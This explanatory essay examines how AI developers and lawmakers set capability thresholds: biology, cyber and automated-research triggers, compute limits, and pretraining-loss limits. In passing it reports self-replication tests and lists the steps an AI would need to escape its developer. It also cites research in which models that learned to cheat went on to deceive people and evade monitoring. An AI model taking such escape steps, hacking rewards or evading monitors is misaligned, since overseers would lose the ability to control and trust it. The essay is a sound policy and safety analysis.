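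| Automated AI research | Replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or double the pace of AI progress | "High": be worth a mid-career engineer to every researcher; "Critical": automate research fully, or make a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | Speed up AI progress substantially, or automate any Google team that works on improving AI |

The lower biology thresholds look alike, but each depends on a word such as "significantly" or "meaningfully" that nobody has quantified. In November 2025, Google DeepMind judged that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the company's threshold, while Anthropic and OpenAI were already treating some of their models as if they had reached theirs. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the models differed or the companies interpreted similar words differently.

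OpenAI's reference to the tools of 2021 is useful because it fixes the date of the baseline. Without a fixed date, every company could argue that its model adds nothing because a novice could get the same help from a competitor's model.

Google DeepMind's wording is closer to a risk threshold, while OpenAI's is closer to a capability threshold. Anterola and colleagues point out that a model could therefore reach OpenAI's "High" threshold for cyberattacks without reaching Google DeepMind's corresponding threshold.

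Anthropic has no cyber threshold. Its May 2025 policy named the ability to automate sophisticated, destructive attacks as a possible serious risk, but left the threshold and safeguards for later because they were "not clear at present". The company rewrote the policy in February 2026 and dropped the category without setting a threshold. Two months later it announced Claude Mythos Preview, which completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in six out of ten attempts in tests by Britain's AI Security Institute. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released the same month, completed it in two out of ten. OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 "High", added safeguards and gave vetted users a separate route to it, while Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold to apply to Mythos Preview.

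Anthropic did take precautions. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Opus 4.7 Part 1* describes how the company was using its next model, Claude Opus 4.7, to test filters against cyber misuse before applying them to Mythos. The post also notes that cyberattacks were still missing from Anthropic's list of key risks. Anthropic could reverse these precautions without breaking a promise.

### Protection without proof

Anthropic made its first important decision under its biology threshold in May 2025. *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* (Perrigo) reports that the company's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said Claude Opus 4 had been better than earlier models at advising novices on producing biological weapons. This did not show that a novice could succeed with the model's help. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) reports that after trials with people, questioning by experts and tests of virology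 knowledge, the company could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold. It released Opus 4 with its "AI Safety Level 3" (ASL-3) protections, which include filters for weapons-related requests and answers, and tighter security around the weights. Anthropic later called this "a precautionary decision".

OpenAI did much the same in July 2025 with ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on the web for its user. The company treated the system as "High" in biology while stating that it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It treated GPT-5 the same way that summer.

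Both companies were applying a *rule-out test*, under which the protections apply unless the developer can show that the model has not crossed the threshold, so they also apply when the evidence is uncertain. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* in force in May 2025 required the company to have the ASL-3 protections in place when it deployed a model, unless the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds.

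How much this costs depends on how good the tests are. Suppose 10 of every 100 new models have the dangerous capability. All 10 pass the test, but so do 27 of the 90 harmless ones. The company then protects 37 models, and about 73% of its alarms are false. That is still sensible under the cost-loss rule if the protections cost less than 27% of the loss they prevent. Now suppose AI improves until every harmless model passes as well. The test then gives the company no information about which models are dangerous, so it protects all 100, and 90% of its alarms are false.

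Easy tests stop being useful in this way, and harder ones take longer and need more judgement. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research, but wrote that confidently ruling this out was becoming difficult and "more subjective than we would like". To avoid part of this problem, Anthropic had already promised to write a report on sabotage risk, which crossing the threshold would have required, for every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not that model had crossed. When a protection takes little more than staff time, providing it can be less work than arguing about whether it is required.

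Filters on biology have larger downsides, and legitimate scientists bear much of the burden. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that researchers developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. A filter that blocked everything about toxins would hinder such work, but people with bad intentions know how to disguise a dangerous request as ordinary research.

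The rule-out test also needs a margin, and Anthropic has become less exact about its size. Its first policy, from 2023, called for a sixfold buffer in scale between a tested model and the threshold. In October 2024, the company admitted that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish this buffer. It then dropped the number because nobody could yet predict the right margin with confidence, which left "sufficiently far away" without a measure.

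### Two attempts to test for danger

The most direct attempt to measure "help" in biology is a randomised trial by Hong and colleagues, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). The trial split 153 novices into two groups and gave both real laboratory tasks that together resembled part of the work of producing a virus. Both groups could use the internet, and one could also use AI models from mid-2025. About 5.2% of the group with AI completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the group without it.

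Those percentages represent only four or five people in each group, so they are weak evidence that AI didn't help. The group with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. In growing cells, for example, 69% succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group. When the researchers pooled the tasks, their best estimate was that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI could have hindered the novices slightly or more than doubled their chances. A company that wanted to apply the word "significantly" would still have to decide whether 1.4 was enough.

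The result is some evidence that the protections of mid-2025 were a false alarm, a risk that anyone using a rule-out test accepts in advance. It is much weaker evidence about later models, because the trial took place in the summer of 2025 and the companies had released more capable models by the time its results appeared in February 2026.

Experts disagreed about what a self-replication test should measure. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai announced in December 2024 that AI had passed a "red line" because two openly available models could copy themselves. Meta's Llama-3.1-70B succeeded in five of ten trials and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B in nine. In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory published tests that included some of the same models and found that none of the models it tested had crossed its own red line for self-replication. Most had not reached the "yellow line" that it uses as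 an early warning.

The Fudan team counted a success when a model started a separate, working copy of itself. The model's files were already on the computer, and the researchers had given it a program that let it run commands, so the ability amounts to copying files and starting a program. To escape its developer, an AI would also have to get its weights out of a guarded system, find and pay for other computers, and avoid being shut down. Someone could accept all of Fudan's results and still deny that the models could do any of this. Anthropic had already demoted its own threshold for autonomous replication in October 2024, to a "checkpoint" that would lead to more testing, because it had decided that the abilities it originally had in mind did not call for ASL-3 protections.

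### "A very literal reading"

By April 2026, the wording of Anthropic's upper biology threshold had become a problem. It covered any model that could "significantly help" threat actors, such as expert-backed teams with moderate resources, to create and use weapons with the potential for damage far beyond that of Covid-19. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, the company conceded that, taken at face value, this described Opus 4.7 and "many models already". But it called this "a very literal reading" that did not match the risks its policy was about. It judged that Opus 4.7 had not crossed the threshold and said it would probably revise the wording. It also had a low opinion of the lower threshold, and found it hard to be confident whether any model passed it.

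The revision took effect on 26 May, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) keeps the new wording. The threshold now depends on whether a model can "functionally substitute" for the scarce experts whose absence is the main barrier to novel weapons. Anthropic's example is a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. The model meets the threshold if it lets this team do everything from design to deployment, when in a world with no AI models better than those of 2023 the team would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists.

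Anthropic's reason for the change was that the old wording missed the risk it was meant to cover, and this is largely persuasive. An expert team gets significant help from any tool that finds and summarises papers quickly. A threshold that covers every such tool can't distinguish an ordinary research assistant from a model that removes the main obstacle to a pandemic weapon. The new text is also stricter in one respect, because it includes weapons with effects comparable to those of Covid-19, while the old text required potential damage "far beyond" that. But the amount of help required rose from significant assistance to the replacement of a world-class specialist, which made the threshold much harder to cross.

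The timing is harder to defend. Anthropic changed the threshold after admitting that, on a plain reading, its model had crossed it. Two days after the change, it published the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, with evaluations under the revised policy. It had done similar things before. In 2023 it promised to define the ASL-4 safety level before it reached ASL-3. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* reported that the company then treated Opus 4 as an ASL-3 model without having publicly defined ASL-4. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to an October 2024 revision. Anthropic's change log records the decision to drop the commitment under 31 March 2025, less than two months before Opus 4 launched. On 14 May, eight days before the launch, the company stopped requiring its ASL-3 security to protect against theft by sophisticated insiders.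 It argued that few employees would be capable of such a theft and that the danger came mainly from large numbers of users.

Each of these changes had a stated reason, and some of the reasons are persuasive, but critics object to the arrangement as a whole. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, expected the policy to have some influence on the company's actions, but wrote that because Anthropic can change the contents whenever it likes, "the central principle is trust". Outsiders can learn from such a policy what the company currently intends, but the policy does little to bind it. Anthropic does have to get its board's approval, consult a trust that oversees its public mission, and publish every change. Outsiders therefore can't stop a change, but they can see when one is made, which is more than WHO's critics could do when WHO edited its website in 2009.

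The change mattered less than the argument might suggest. Under the current policy, if a model crosses the upper threshold, Anthropic must extend its existing protections to a wider range of uses and share its analysis of the threat with policymakers, but it does not have to stop.

Anthropic has placed its later models between the two biology thresholds. It treated Claude Opus 5 as having reached the lower threshold but not the upper one. In September it put Claude Opus 5.5 above the lower threshold too, and in November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2, its most capable released model, had not crossed the upper one. Outside experts have questioned whether Anthropic's tests can still support such judgements. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* noted that, as far as its authors knew, Anthropic had introduced no new automated test for the upper threshold since May.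 They wanted Anthropic to develop new automated tests with outsiders, run larger trials with people and commission independent assessments.

### A threshold met by expectation

Anthropic has revised its threshold for automated AI research even more often. The company crosses it if its models could replace its whole research staff at no more than about five times the cost, or if there is "dramatic acceleration", meaning that AI progress runs at double its normal rate and automation is plausibly a substantial part of the reason.

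Doubling the rate of progress here means making two normal years' gains in one year. If computing power grows threefold in a normal year and the methods become three times as efficient, the combined gain is ninefold. Two normal years then bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), so at double the rate, that gain takes one year.

Anthropic's threshold of doubled progress has needed further clarification. In April 2026 Anthropic specified that it meant twice the progress, not twice the productivity of its researchers, since doubling the work put in may not double the progress. In July it considered a case in which AI tools speed research up a great deal while other sources of progress dry up, so the overall rate stays flat. Anthropic decided that this would not count, because the threshold is supposed to detect the start of a process in which AI improves itself faster and faster. Anthropic acknowledges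 in its change log that this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

The measured acceleration then came out almost exactly at the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic's August risk report put it at "less than a factor of 2". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the unredacted version. It considered it plausible that the company had crossed the threshold by 15 July, though most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking it had not. Nobody can measure the pace of AI progress to within 0.03, so they could not tell from the figures whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. It was also unclear from the figures how much of the speed-up was due to AI.

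On 10 November Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this determination on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on observations of current models. One day earlier, the system card for Mythos 5.2 had stated that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the direction of the company's research.

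The policy allows this because it applies when Anthropic will "observe or expect" a doubling. The case for including "expect" is strong, because the research behind faster progress is already finished by the time the progress shows up in test results. A company that waits for observations will always act late, whereas acting on expectations in effect puts the trigger ahead of the danger threshold. But a forecast is much harder to check than a measurement. Anthropic did not disclose which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected from them, and METR listed forecasts among the material it could not publish because of the company's redactions.

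### What a crossing requires

In Karnofsky's version, a developer whose protections are not ready has to wait. Anthropic's earlier policies contained that promise, and the rewrite of February 2026 made it conditional. For models past the automated-research threshold, the company now promises to delay in two situations:

- It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
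- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It will then delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

These leave out a close race against a competitor with poor protections. Anthropic argues that if careful companies stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, which might make the world less safe. The argument is serious, but the company considered such a race likely enough to rewrite its policy for it, so the promise to delay may well not apply when people most want it to.

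Some promises remain unconditional. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company will maintain at least its ASL-3 protections for models past the biology thresholds, whatever its competitors do. But deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold is of limited use if nobody checks that the protections are then switched on. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports the company's admission, in the August risk report, that the filters had not covered contractors' conversations with its models from May 2025, when they were introduced, until April 2026.

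A company can also act without a trigger. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the pause in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Since April, its policy had stated explicitly that the company could pause whenever it thought fit. That freedom is valuable when the thresholds are badly drawn, but it gives outsiders no way to predict when the company will pause, or to object when it doesn't.

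### A common floor for cyberattacks, and none for biology

Anterola and colleagues tried to replace the companies' separate lines with a minimum that outsiders could check. They start from expected harm, as Koessler and her co-authors recommended. For each kind of attack:

expected harm = attempts per year × probability of success × harm per success

The harm that AI adds is the expected harm with AI minus the expected harm without it, summed over all kinds of attack. If criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, succeed in 10% of them and do $1 million of damage with each success, the expected harm is $100 million a year. If AI raises the attempts to 1,200 and the success rate to 15%, the expected harm rises to $180 million, so AI has added $80 million. The method then multiplies the added harm by a factor for how widely the company releases the model. The factor for public access is 1. Restricting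 access to vetted users in a way that cut exposure by 90% would lower the factor to 0.1 and the added harm to $8 million.

For the real calculation, they assumed that cybercrime without AI costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a plausible range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. They estimated that public access to a model like Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year. To bring that added cost below $1 billion, the company would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of what public access allows.

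The paper makes clear that these figures are uncertain. Most of the inputs are the researchers' own guesses, adjusted to add up to $500 billion. The researchers also left out any benefit of AI to defenders, although nearly three-quarters of the added harm comes from phishing and other common attacks, where defensive AI is probably strongest. Removing all of that harm would still leave about $18 billion. The $1 billion limit is harder to defend. It comes from California's SB 53, where it refers to the damage from a single incident, while the $68 billion is a yearly total made up mostly of small crimes. As a yearly limit, $1 billion would be 0.2% of the assumed cost of cybercrime, and many ordinary technologies that criminals find useful might add more harm than that.

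Their proposed floor does not depend on these sums. A model would need stronger safeguards once it could complete the 32-step network attack at all within a fixed computing budget. The budget has to be fixed because models get further when they can work for longer. No model completed the attack before 2026, so the first success marks a real change and is easier to defend as a threshold than a success rate of, say, 5%. Both GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview would have crossed this threshold in April 2026, regardless of their makers' own policies.

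Test results still depend partly on chance. A model that succeeds in 5% of its attempts has about a 60% chance of failing ten times in a row (0.95^10), so a ten-attempt test would usually miss its capability. The researchers try to guard against lucky successes by requiring the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero. With their method, though, a single success always meets this requirement, so the requirement has no effect. Running more attempts would reduce the risk of missing a danger, and requiring two or three successes would reduce the risk of counting a fluke.

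The same method produced no floor for biology. The researchers divide an attack into six stages, from planning to evading detection, and multiply the probabilities of completing each one. AI models mostly help with information, which matters in only some stages, while the others depend on materials, equipment and practical skill.

Suppose a group has a 30% chance of completing each of two stages that depend on information and a 10% chance of completing each of four practical stages. Its chance of completing all six is 0.3² × 0.1⁴, or about 1 in 110,000. If AI raises the chance at each informational stage to 90%, the overall chance rises ninefold, but only to about 1 in 12,000. If the chance at each practical stage is also 30%, the overall chance is 81 times as high again, or about 1 in 150. The result therefore depends most on how hard the practical stages are, but existing tests concentrate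 on the informational ones. Multiplying the chances can also make an attack look harder than it is, because some stages can be completed in several ways and a group that fails at one can try another.

The researchers did not estimate how many groups would attempt an attack or how many people a successful one would kill. They concluded that the evidence was too thin to support a limit. Better trials could provide some of the missing evidence, as Hong and colleagues showed for some of the laboratory work, but nobody can safely run a realistic trial of the last stages.

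## Computing power and prediction scores as stand-ins for dangerous AI

AI companies defined their capability thresholds with words such as "significantly", and people then disagreed about what those words covered. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States avoided much of that disagreement by basing thresholds on the amount of computation used to train a model. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a different number, which measures how well a model predicts text. Both numbers are far easier to measure than danger, but their relation to danger depends on how companies build their models, which keeps changing.

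### Counting operations

Training a language model takes an enormous number of additions and multiplications. Engineers usually estimate the total like this:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the words and parts of words in the training text. Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes about 2.4 × 10^25 operations. Doubling both brings the total to about 9.6 × 10^25.

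A developer has to plan both quantities before it reserves the chips, so it knows the rough total before training ends, and often before training starts. Tests of what a model can do can't be run until there is a model to test. Lawmakers can also agree on a computing threshold without agreeing on what "dangerous" means. Someone who fears engineered viruses and someone who fears AI that escapes human control can support the same threshold, much as governments with different fears about Iran could support one enrichment limit.

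| Law | Operations | What crossing the line sets off |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | The law presumes that the model has "high-impact capabilities". The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | The developer must publish a report when it releases the model and report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. If its yearly revenue exceeds $500 million, it must also publish a safety framework and follow it |
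| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 10^26 | A developer with yearly revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |

Exceeding the European computing threshold creates only a presumption of systemic risk. A developer can argue that its model does not pose such a risk, and the Commission can impose the same duties on a model below the threshold if other evidence points to danger. California's law has no comparable way to cover an individual model below its threshold.

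These lines determine which companies have to test, plan and report, but don't stop any company from training or releasing a model. The duties are fairly cheap. Suppose they cost $2 million for each model and would prevent a loss of $1 billion if the model were dangerous. Under the cost-loss rule, they are worth imposing when the probability of danger is above 0.2%. A low line therefore makes sense for such duties, even if it catches many harmless models. A ban at the same line would cost far more, so it would need much better evidence that the models above the line were dangerous.

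### Frontier models below the line

In January 2025, Caputo warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that new AI laws largely assumed more capable AI would come from bigger training runs. Companies were already turning to other methods, such as letting a model reason for longer before it answers. The operations a model performs while answering a user do not count towards the total used to train it.

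The clearest evidence of the problem came on 4 December 2026, when Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company had released that year had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Some had taken far fewer, and some of the models below 10^26 had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong forum post, notes that these totals include the later stages of training as well as the first.

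According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, McCandlish credited better algorithms for much of the recent progress. He expected AI to speed up the search for better algorithms, so capabilities might grow faster even if training runs did not. He also argued that relying on the 10^26 FLOP threshold alone had left the Hugging Face break-in outside regulation. Outsiders can't easily check this claim because AI companies usually keep their training totals secret, and McCandlish acknowledged that Anthropic did not know other developers' figures.

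Anthropic may still be subject to California's law despite the disclosure, because some of the duties fall on any company that has trained at least one model above the threshold, and "most" leaves room for a few larger models. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on backslashN's post, thought that Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models might well be among them. But duties tied to a particular model, such as the report due at its release, do not apply to a model below the threshold, however capable it is.

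Since June, Anthropic has proposed lowering the American threshold to 10^25, the European figure. McCandlish expected this to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently. If that is right, the proposal is not obviously an attempt to burden rivals.

Lowering the line would help, though perhaps not for long. If better methods cut the operations needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations now would take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years and 3.7 × 10^24 in three. Lowering the line tenfold would then make up for only about two years of progress. The 20% enrichment line does not become outdated in this way, because the physics of uranium stays the same. Lawmakers could lower the line on a schedule or adjust the count for efficiency, but the adjustment would require someone to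 measure efficiency and would make the count much less simple. Each reduction would also cover more ordinary models, though California and New York limit the burden by reserving their heaviest duties for companies with large revenues.

The problem is more serious for international agreements that would limit AI by monitoring large groups of chips. backslashN feared that a country or company might soon train dangerous models with too little computing power to monitor. Nesov replied that this depends on how much computing power the dangerous capabilities require. If a model took 3 × 10^26 operations and methods have since become three times as efficient, a rival still needs 10^26 to match it, and more to go beyond it. McCandlish likewise still considers computing power essential to AI research, but a poor guide to the frontier when used alone.

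### Scoring prediction instead

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks such as writing code, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward.

*Pretraining loss* measures the result of the first stage. Researchers take text that the model has not seen and record the probability p that it gave to each token that actually came next. The loss is the average over all the tokens of:

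−ln(p)

A lower loss means better predictions. A loss of 0.99 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 37%. That probability rises to about 45% at a loss of 0.80 and about 50% at 0.70. *Perplexity* is e raised to the power of the loss, so researchers often call the loss log-perplexity.

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published OpenAI's scores and argued that all developers should track this measure. Pachocki describes most of the methods developers use as merely harnessing the intelligence that a model gains from learning to predict text. The score also reflects improvements that a count of operations misses. If a new algorithm reaches the same loss with a tenth of the operations, the model may fall below a limit on computing power even though it predicts text equally well. This would be true no matter how much of the research AI had done.

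*OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI's pretraining loss was about 0.99 with GPT-3.5 and has since dropped below 0.8. Most of the recent fall was sudden. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Going from 0.80 to 0.70 would take about four and a half years at the old rate and eight months at the new one.

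Pachocki expected "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70, but did not know what they would be. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes his proposal for "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would promise not to cross each limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example was a successor to the current monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour.

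Eight days later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, adopted the idea in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wanted AI laboratories to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to require proof of adequate safeguards before anyone passed each limit. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen if they didn't.

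It isn't surprising that they left out the number. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of AI development, remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale. A limit of 0.70 could therefore mark only roughly where people's experience of AI ends, not a known danger, though that might still be a good reason to stop and look. Setting the milestone for starting again may be harder. Everyone could agree on whether a model had reached 0.70 and still disagree about whether a new monitor was good enough, so the dispute over definitions would move from the trigger to the milestone.

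### Equal scores, different models

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded for the company by publishing its own loss curve. He called loss "an excellent research tool" but saw three problems with using it as a limit, including that it does not capture reinforcement learning. The capability scores below are from an internal Anthropic index, as reported in 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news article on the response. The losses are from *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (2026), by the Chinese blogger 极客慢生活.

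| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902 to 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but o1 is much more capable. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 to reinforcement learning. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the most capable of the four models.

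These examples come from the period when loss was least informative. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, because nearly all the progress came from later stages of training. Loss has since fallen quickly again, and it is probably more informative about today's models than it was about those of 2024. Pachocki also listed progress outside pretraining among the measure's weaknesses and asked for "other measurements" alongside it.

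Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress would continue under a limit on loss. Among open-weight models with the same perplexity, Ivanov found that capability still rose about half as fast as it did at the frontier, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. Ivanov was unsure whether this would hold for the leading companies. If it did, a limit could at most halve the speed of progress, and it would probably do less because the companies would move effort into reinforcement learning.

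### How a company could fail the test on purpose

Kaplan also objected that a company could make its model's loss look worse while barely reducing the model's real ability. Companies normally want a low loss, so they have had little reason to do this, but a limit based on loss would give them one. Economists call the general problem Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to become unreliable once people have something to gain by changing it.

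Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, observe that a company could surely build a very capable model that never used the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly wherever a Z occurred. Suppose that one token in 200 contains a Z and the model gives each a probability of one in a million. Each would then add 13.8 to the total loss instead of perhaps 0.7, raising the average by about 0.065. A model's average loss would rise from 0.69 to about 0.76, with barely any loss of useful ability. An inspector could probably detect this trick by training the model briefly on normal text and seeing whether the loss fell sharply. That test requires access to the model, though, and other tricks might be harder to find.

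Scores can also mislead when nobody is cheating. Companies split text into tokens differently, and Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 800. One splits the passage into 1,000 tokens, for a loss of 0.80 per token, and the other splits it into 1,250, for a loss of 0.64. If developers had to stop when the loss per token fell below 0.70, only the second model's developer would have to stop. OpenAI employees replied that this was easy to adjust for, and they are right, since one can divide the total loss by the number of characters instead. But Davidmanheim objected that a company proposing a common rule in good faith should not leave its competitors to explain why the rule has to change to be fair.

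Prediction scores also depend on the text used to test the model. OpenAI tested its models on its own unpublished code, which other companies don't have. A common limit would need a common test that no developer could train on, presumably held by someone independent. OpenAI acknowledged that its test set was small. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the sudden fall in the models' loss might be an artefact of the measurement, though Mowshowitz doubted this.

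Despite these problems, loss may still be better than some alternatives. Davidmanheim thought it was harder to game than most other plausible measures, unless a company deliberately sabotaged its score on a particular dataset. Larsen and his co-authors thought it was harder to game than a promise to write a convincing argument that a model is safe. They thought a limit on loss would be good, but not as good as other ways of slowing AI.

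### Pushing work towards the riskier stage

Kaplan's last objection was that a limit on pretraining alone might make AI more dangerous. Companies could keep improving their models through more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk that models will act against their developers' intentions. Reinforcement learning teaches a model to do whatever earns the reward, which sometimes means cheating. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and Kaplan wrote that flawed ones had contributed to some recent incidents. 极客慢生活 also cites Anthropic research from November 2025, in which models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks went on to deceive people and evade monitoring in other situations.

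This objection is different from the complaint that loss misses some progress. A stand-in that misses half the danger could still be useful if the missed half stayed the same. But if the limit makes that half grow, the total danger might rise while the score stays within the limit. That depends on how much companies could gain from extra reinforcement learning, and on whether they improved the environments as they added more. Nobody has measured either well. Lorica notes that companies could also spend the time finding better training methods, and progress might then jump once the limit rose.

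Kaplan wanted to track three other things alongside loss: how capable a model is after all its training, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These are much closer to what people fear, but they are harder to measure. Anthropic had already struggled to determine whether its own research had doubled in speed. Loss is a closer measure of the danger than the number of operations, and the speed-up of research is closer still, but each is harder for an outsider to check than the one before.

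### A profit figure for AGI

OpenAI's agreements with Microsoft, its largest backer, also used a number to stand in for a disputed idea, artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The agreements limited Microsoft's rights once OpenAI reached AGI, so billions of dollars depended on what the term meant.

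In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that, under a 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, OpenAI would reach AGI only when it had systems that could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

This is absurd as a description of intelligence. A company could earn $100 billion from a fairly limited product with many customers, while a system that outperformed every human expert might earn very little if competitors gave similar systems away. It makes more sense as a term in a financial contract, because it let Microsoft keep its rights until the technology could generate the returns promised to investors. It would be a terrible trigger for a safety rule, since a model can be dangerous long before it is profitable. It also left room for dispute, because someone had to judge whether a system was able to generate profits it had not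 yet earned.

In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft changed their arrangement so that a panel of independent experts would have to verify any claim by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel did so. The change replaced a number with the panel's judgement. OpenAI could no longer decide the question alone, but the experts still had no settled criteria for what to look for.

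The companies amended the contract again in April 2026. OpenAI's revenue payments now run until 2030, up to a total cap, regardless of its technological progress, so the companies no longer need a definition of AGI for those payments. A fixed date works for dividing money because both sides can price the uncertainty in advance. It would be much less useful for deciding when a model needs stronger protections, since the danger may arrive before or after that date.

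### "Super intelligence" and "capabilities activities"

A US order of September 2026 defines "super intelligence" as all AI. This avoids disputes over whether a system is intelligent enough to qualify, and it suits a rule meant to cover the whole technology. But the definition doesn't distinguish a spam filter from a model that breaks into computers, so a safety rule that used it as a trigger would either apply to every AI system or need another test to pick out the dangerous ones.

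The order's definition could also cause confusion. When Altman and Brockman proposed limits on superintelligence that November, they meant AI far more capable than people. Under the order's definition, their proposal would mean limiting software that millions of people already use.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), a proposal to slow AI research, uses a broad definition more carefully. It calls for companies to disclose how they divide their computing power, with an independent auditor to check, and then to move much of it away from research that makes AI more capable. In its example, a company cuts the share spent on such research from 64% to 19% and raises the share spent on serving customers from 19% to 51%. The paper roughly estimates that a 15% cap on capabilities work from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves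 itself, by a year.

The cap requires a definition of the work it limits. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, set three requirements for such a definition. First, restricting the work it covers should slow AI progress substantially. Second, this should hold even if companies rename or rearrange their work to avoid the cap. Third, reasonable experts should mostly agree on how to classify an activity, even when they disagree about how much it improves AI. The third requirement keeps disagreements about probabilities for a particular project from reopening the dispute over the definition.

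The simplest definition that meets all three would count everything an AI company does. Westover and Sheffield prefer a narrower one, because companies should be able to use the rest of their computing power for safety research, and because giving outsiders access to models spreads power and information about what the models can do. Where the boundary is unclear, they would rather count harmless work as capabilities research than miss work that speeds up AI. They ignore activities that use very little computing power.

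Suppose a company may use at most 15% of its computing power for capabilities research, and it uses another 10% for work that could be classified either way. If the definition leaves this work out and all of it improves AI, the company can devote 25% to capabilities, two-thirds more than the cap allows. If the definition counts the work and all of it is harmless, the company can use only 5% for actual capabilities research. For someone who wants to slow AI down, leaving the work out is clearly the worse mistake.

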